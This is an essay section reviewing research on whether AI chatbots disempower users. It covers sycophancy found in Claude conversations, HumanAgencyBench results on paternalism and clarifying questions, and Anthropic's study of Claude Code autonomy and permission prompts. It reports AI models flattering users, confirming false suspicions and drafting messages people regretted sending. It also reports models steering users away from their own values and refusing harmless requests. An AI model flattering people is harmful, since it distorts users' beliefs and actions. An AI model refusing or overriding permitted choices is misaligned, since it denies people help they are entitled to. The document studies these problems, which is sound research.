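Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. To protect privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations and rated the relevant ones for signs of what the researchers call disempowerment. On a test set, over 95% of the models' ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale.

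Sharma and colleagues call someone disempowered when their beliefs become less accurate, their value judgments stop being their own, or their actions no longer fit their values. This differs from what researchers measure when they reward an assistant for widening people's options. A man with every option open to him would still be disempowered by Sharma and colleagues' definition if a chatbot had convinced him that his doctor was poisoning him.

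A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the ratings mostly cover the potential for such harm. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The Indian news site BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports severe potential for distorted actions in one in 6,000. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day in which, for example, an assistant confirms a delusion.

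The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software. Distorted beliefs usually came from flattery rather than from the model making things up. People voiced a suspicion, often about what someone else was thinking, and built on it after the model confirmed it. In the cases involving actions, the model usually wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, and the person sent it. Some of these people came back to say that they had regretted it at once and that the words hadn't been theirs.

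Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell well below average where people had visibly acted against their own values, but stayed above average where they had visibly taken on false beliefs. People can give a low rating to advice they regret, but they have no reason to complain about a falsehood they still believe.

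These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody assigned the conversations at random, so the ratings don't prove that people liked the harmful part. People who seek constant reassurance may rate everything generously. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues deal with that problem, and their results agree with the ratings, so the two studies together make a fairly strong case that immediate approval favours flattery.

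Developers don't have to train on raw approval, however. Sharma and colleagues also tested an Anthropic preference model, which scores answers during training much as a reward model does. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and let the preference model pick the best from larger and larger groups. The share of disempowering answers barely changed as the groups grew, whereas it would have risen if the model had favoured them. Training to be helpful, honest and harmless had apparently removed the bias towards such answers without creating a bias against them.

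The two groups don't quite agree about what a good answer is. When a user asks whether they behaved badly, Cheng and colleagues count it as an improvement if the chatbot says yes. Sharma and colleagues would worry about a chatbot that regularly gives such verdicts, and would prefer it to help users work out what they themselves value. An assistant frank enough to satisfy Cheng and colleagues could therefore be too frank for Sharma and colleagues.

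### Steering people away from what they want

A developer who trains out flattery could overshoot into its opposite, paternalism. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring this in *HumanAgencyBench*. They tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour, and OpenAI's o3 scored the replies by deducting points for listed faults. In a check with 468 people, o3 agreed with the average human score more closely than individual people did.

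One set of tests involves users with very unusual values, such as someone who wants the worse paid of two jobs because its salary is a palindrome. A model scores well if it accepts this and helps, and badly if it steers the person towards the money. The average score was 42.1%. In another set, users ask the model to make an important decision for them, such as whether to leave a job, and promise to do whatever it says. A model scores well if it leaves the decision to the user. The average score was 39.2%, and most models hesitated but then made a recommendation.

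| Developer | Accepts unusual values | Hands important decisions back |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25.1% | 59.5% |
| Meta | 56.2% | 30.3% |
| xAI | 52.0% | 17.8% |

Anthropic's models supported agency best across the six behaviours overall, but were the most inclined to steer people away from unusual values. xAI's models showed nearly the reverse pattern. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest this is because models differ in how readily they follow instructions, since an obedient model will accept a strange wish but will also take over a decision when asked. If that's right, making a model more or less obedient won't by itself improve both scores.

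A model that steers people towards more money isn't necessarily paternalistic in Gerald Dworkin's sense, because argument alone hardly interferes with anyone's liberty. The model may also reasonably doubt that anybody chooses a salary because its digits form a palindrome. A soft paternalist would check whether the person meant it, and o3 might well have deducted points for checking. The man who prefers a clear head to a longer life has a much more familiar reason, so a model that argues against choosing the palindrome might still accept his reason.

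In the test about important decisions, users have decided to let the model choose, and they give reasons such as stress. A model that refuses for their own good is arguably overriding that decision, but Sturgeon and colleagues count the refusal as support for the users' agency. They also count it as support when a model declines to act as a user's partner or financial adviser, though they accept that some people would disagree. Here scores dropped sharply between generations of Claude, from 93.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 12.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

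Outright refusal is harder to interpret, because a model can refuse for reasons other than paternalism. It may mistake a harmless request for a dangerous one, as when a chatbot won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program, or it may be protecting somebody else, as when it won't help with a fraud. Sturgeon and colleagues chose odd values partly to keep such refusals out of their results, because models in early trials had refused requests that seemed harmful. A count of needless refusals would measure paternalism only if it separated them by whom the model was protecting. Researchers could do this by writing two versions of each request, one in which only the user could be harmed and one in which a stranger could, and comparing how often a model refuses each.

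### When assistants stop to ask

Sturgeon and colleagues also gave models requests that lacked a crucial piece of information. On average the models scored 24.2% for asking about it, and 12 of the older ones scored below 10%. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. One older model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 66.9%, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit, made it stop asking. Whether it asked evidently depended on the form of the request as well as on the missing information.

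Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 500,000 real sessions with Claude Code, a programming assistant that can edit files and run commands by itself. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often as tasks became more complex, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

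This is roughly what the assistance-game account would recommend, since asking is more useful when the assistant is less sure what someone wants. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features affect how often it asks. Anthropic also trains its models to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so the habit is partly by design.

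Many of the questions were about how to do a job, not whether the person wanted it done. According to its own classification, Claude stopped 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 21% to collect test results or similar information. It stopped only 13% of the time to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply technical information that Claude lacked or to correct it (32% of interruptions).

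The requirement for approval mostly comes from the software around the model. Claude Code needs the user's permission to edit files or run commands unless the user turns this requirement off, according to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to move from checking each step in advance to watching for trouble.

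That suits programming, where people can usually undo a bad change. In a wider sample of nearly a million actions by AI agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Mistakes by a home assistant that handles someone's medicine would be harder to correct, so its owner would lose more by turning off the permission requests. Nearly half the actions in the sample were software engineering, and the sample doesn't show how often an assistant would ask before acting on someone's health.

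### What developers intend and what models do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that set out how they want their models to behave. In its constitution for Claude, dated January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to base its help on real care for people's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic or dishonest. The company regards flattery as corrosive and moralising as disrespectful. When someone wants to do something legal that is dangerous only to themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy.

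OpenAI puts less emphasis on motive in its Model Spec (27 October 2025 edition). It wants its models to point out when a request seems to conflict with the user's own aims, and then to respect the user's decision. It also tells them not to flatter people or adopt goals beyond those that follow from their instructions and the Spec. Anthropic describes one-sided concern with a limit on it, while OpenAI's version is closer to Russell's machine, which takes its aims from the people it serves. An assistant that followed either document would treat the man with the tablets in much the same way, telling him what he risks by stopping and then leaving the decision to him.

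Neither document is evidence of what a model does. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy before the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o, and agreement with the Spec was one of the things OpenAI considered when choosing rewards. The rewards affected the model's behavior more than the written rule did. But the rule gave OpenAI a standard for calling the result a failure, which it would not have had if its only aim had been users' approval.

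There is a similar contrast at Anthropic, which objects to paternalism but whose models came last at accepting people's unusual values. But Sturgeon and colleagues tested those models in 2025, before Anthropic published this constitution, and the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied are also from before it, so we can't tell from either study whether the new text made a difference. Both companies have since released several new models.

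A larger obstacle is that all these studies compare finished products. Claude, GPT and Grok differ in data, rewards, size and instructions, so nobody can attribute a difference in their behaviour to concern for the user. A model might leave the decision about a job to the user because its training gave weight to the user's independence, or because its makers didn't want the blame for a bad decision. Similarly, a model might flatter because training rewarded approval for its own sake, or because training was meant to improve people's welfare and used approval to measure it.

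To isolate concern, researchers would have to train two copies of one model identically, except that only one is rewarded for how people fare later. They could then test both in situations where the kind answer is unwelcome and earns nothing. If a man wrote that he had stopped taking his tablets and felt wonderful, the copy not rewarded for later outcomes might congratulate him. The other should ask whether his doctor knows, even if he gave it a thumbs-down for asking last time.
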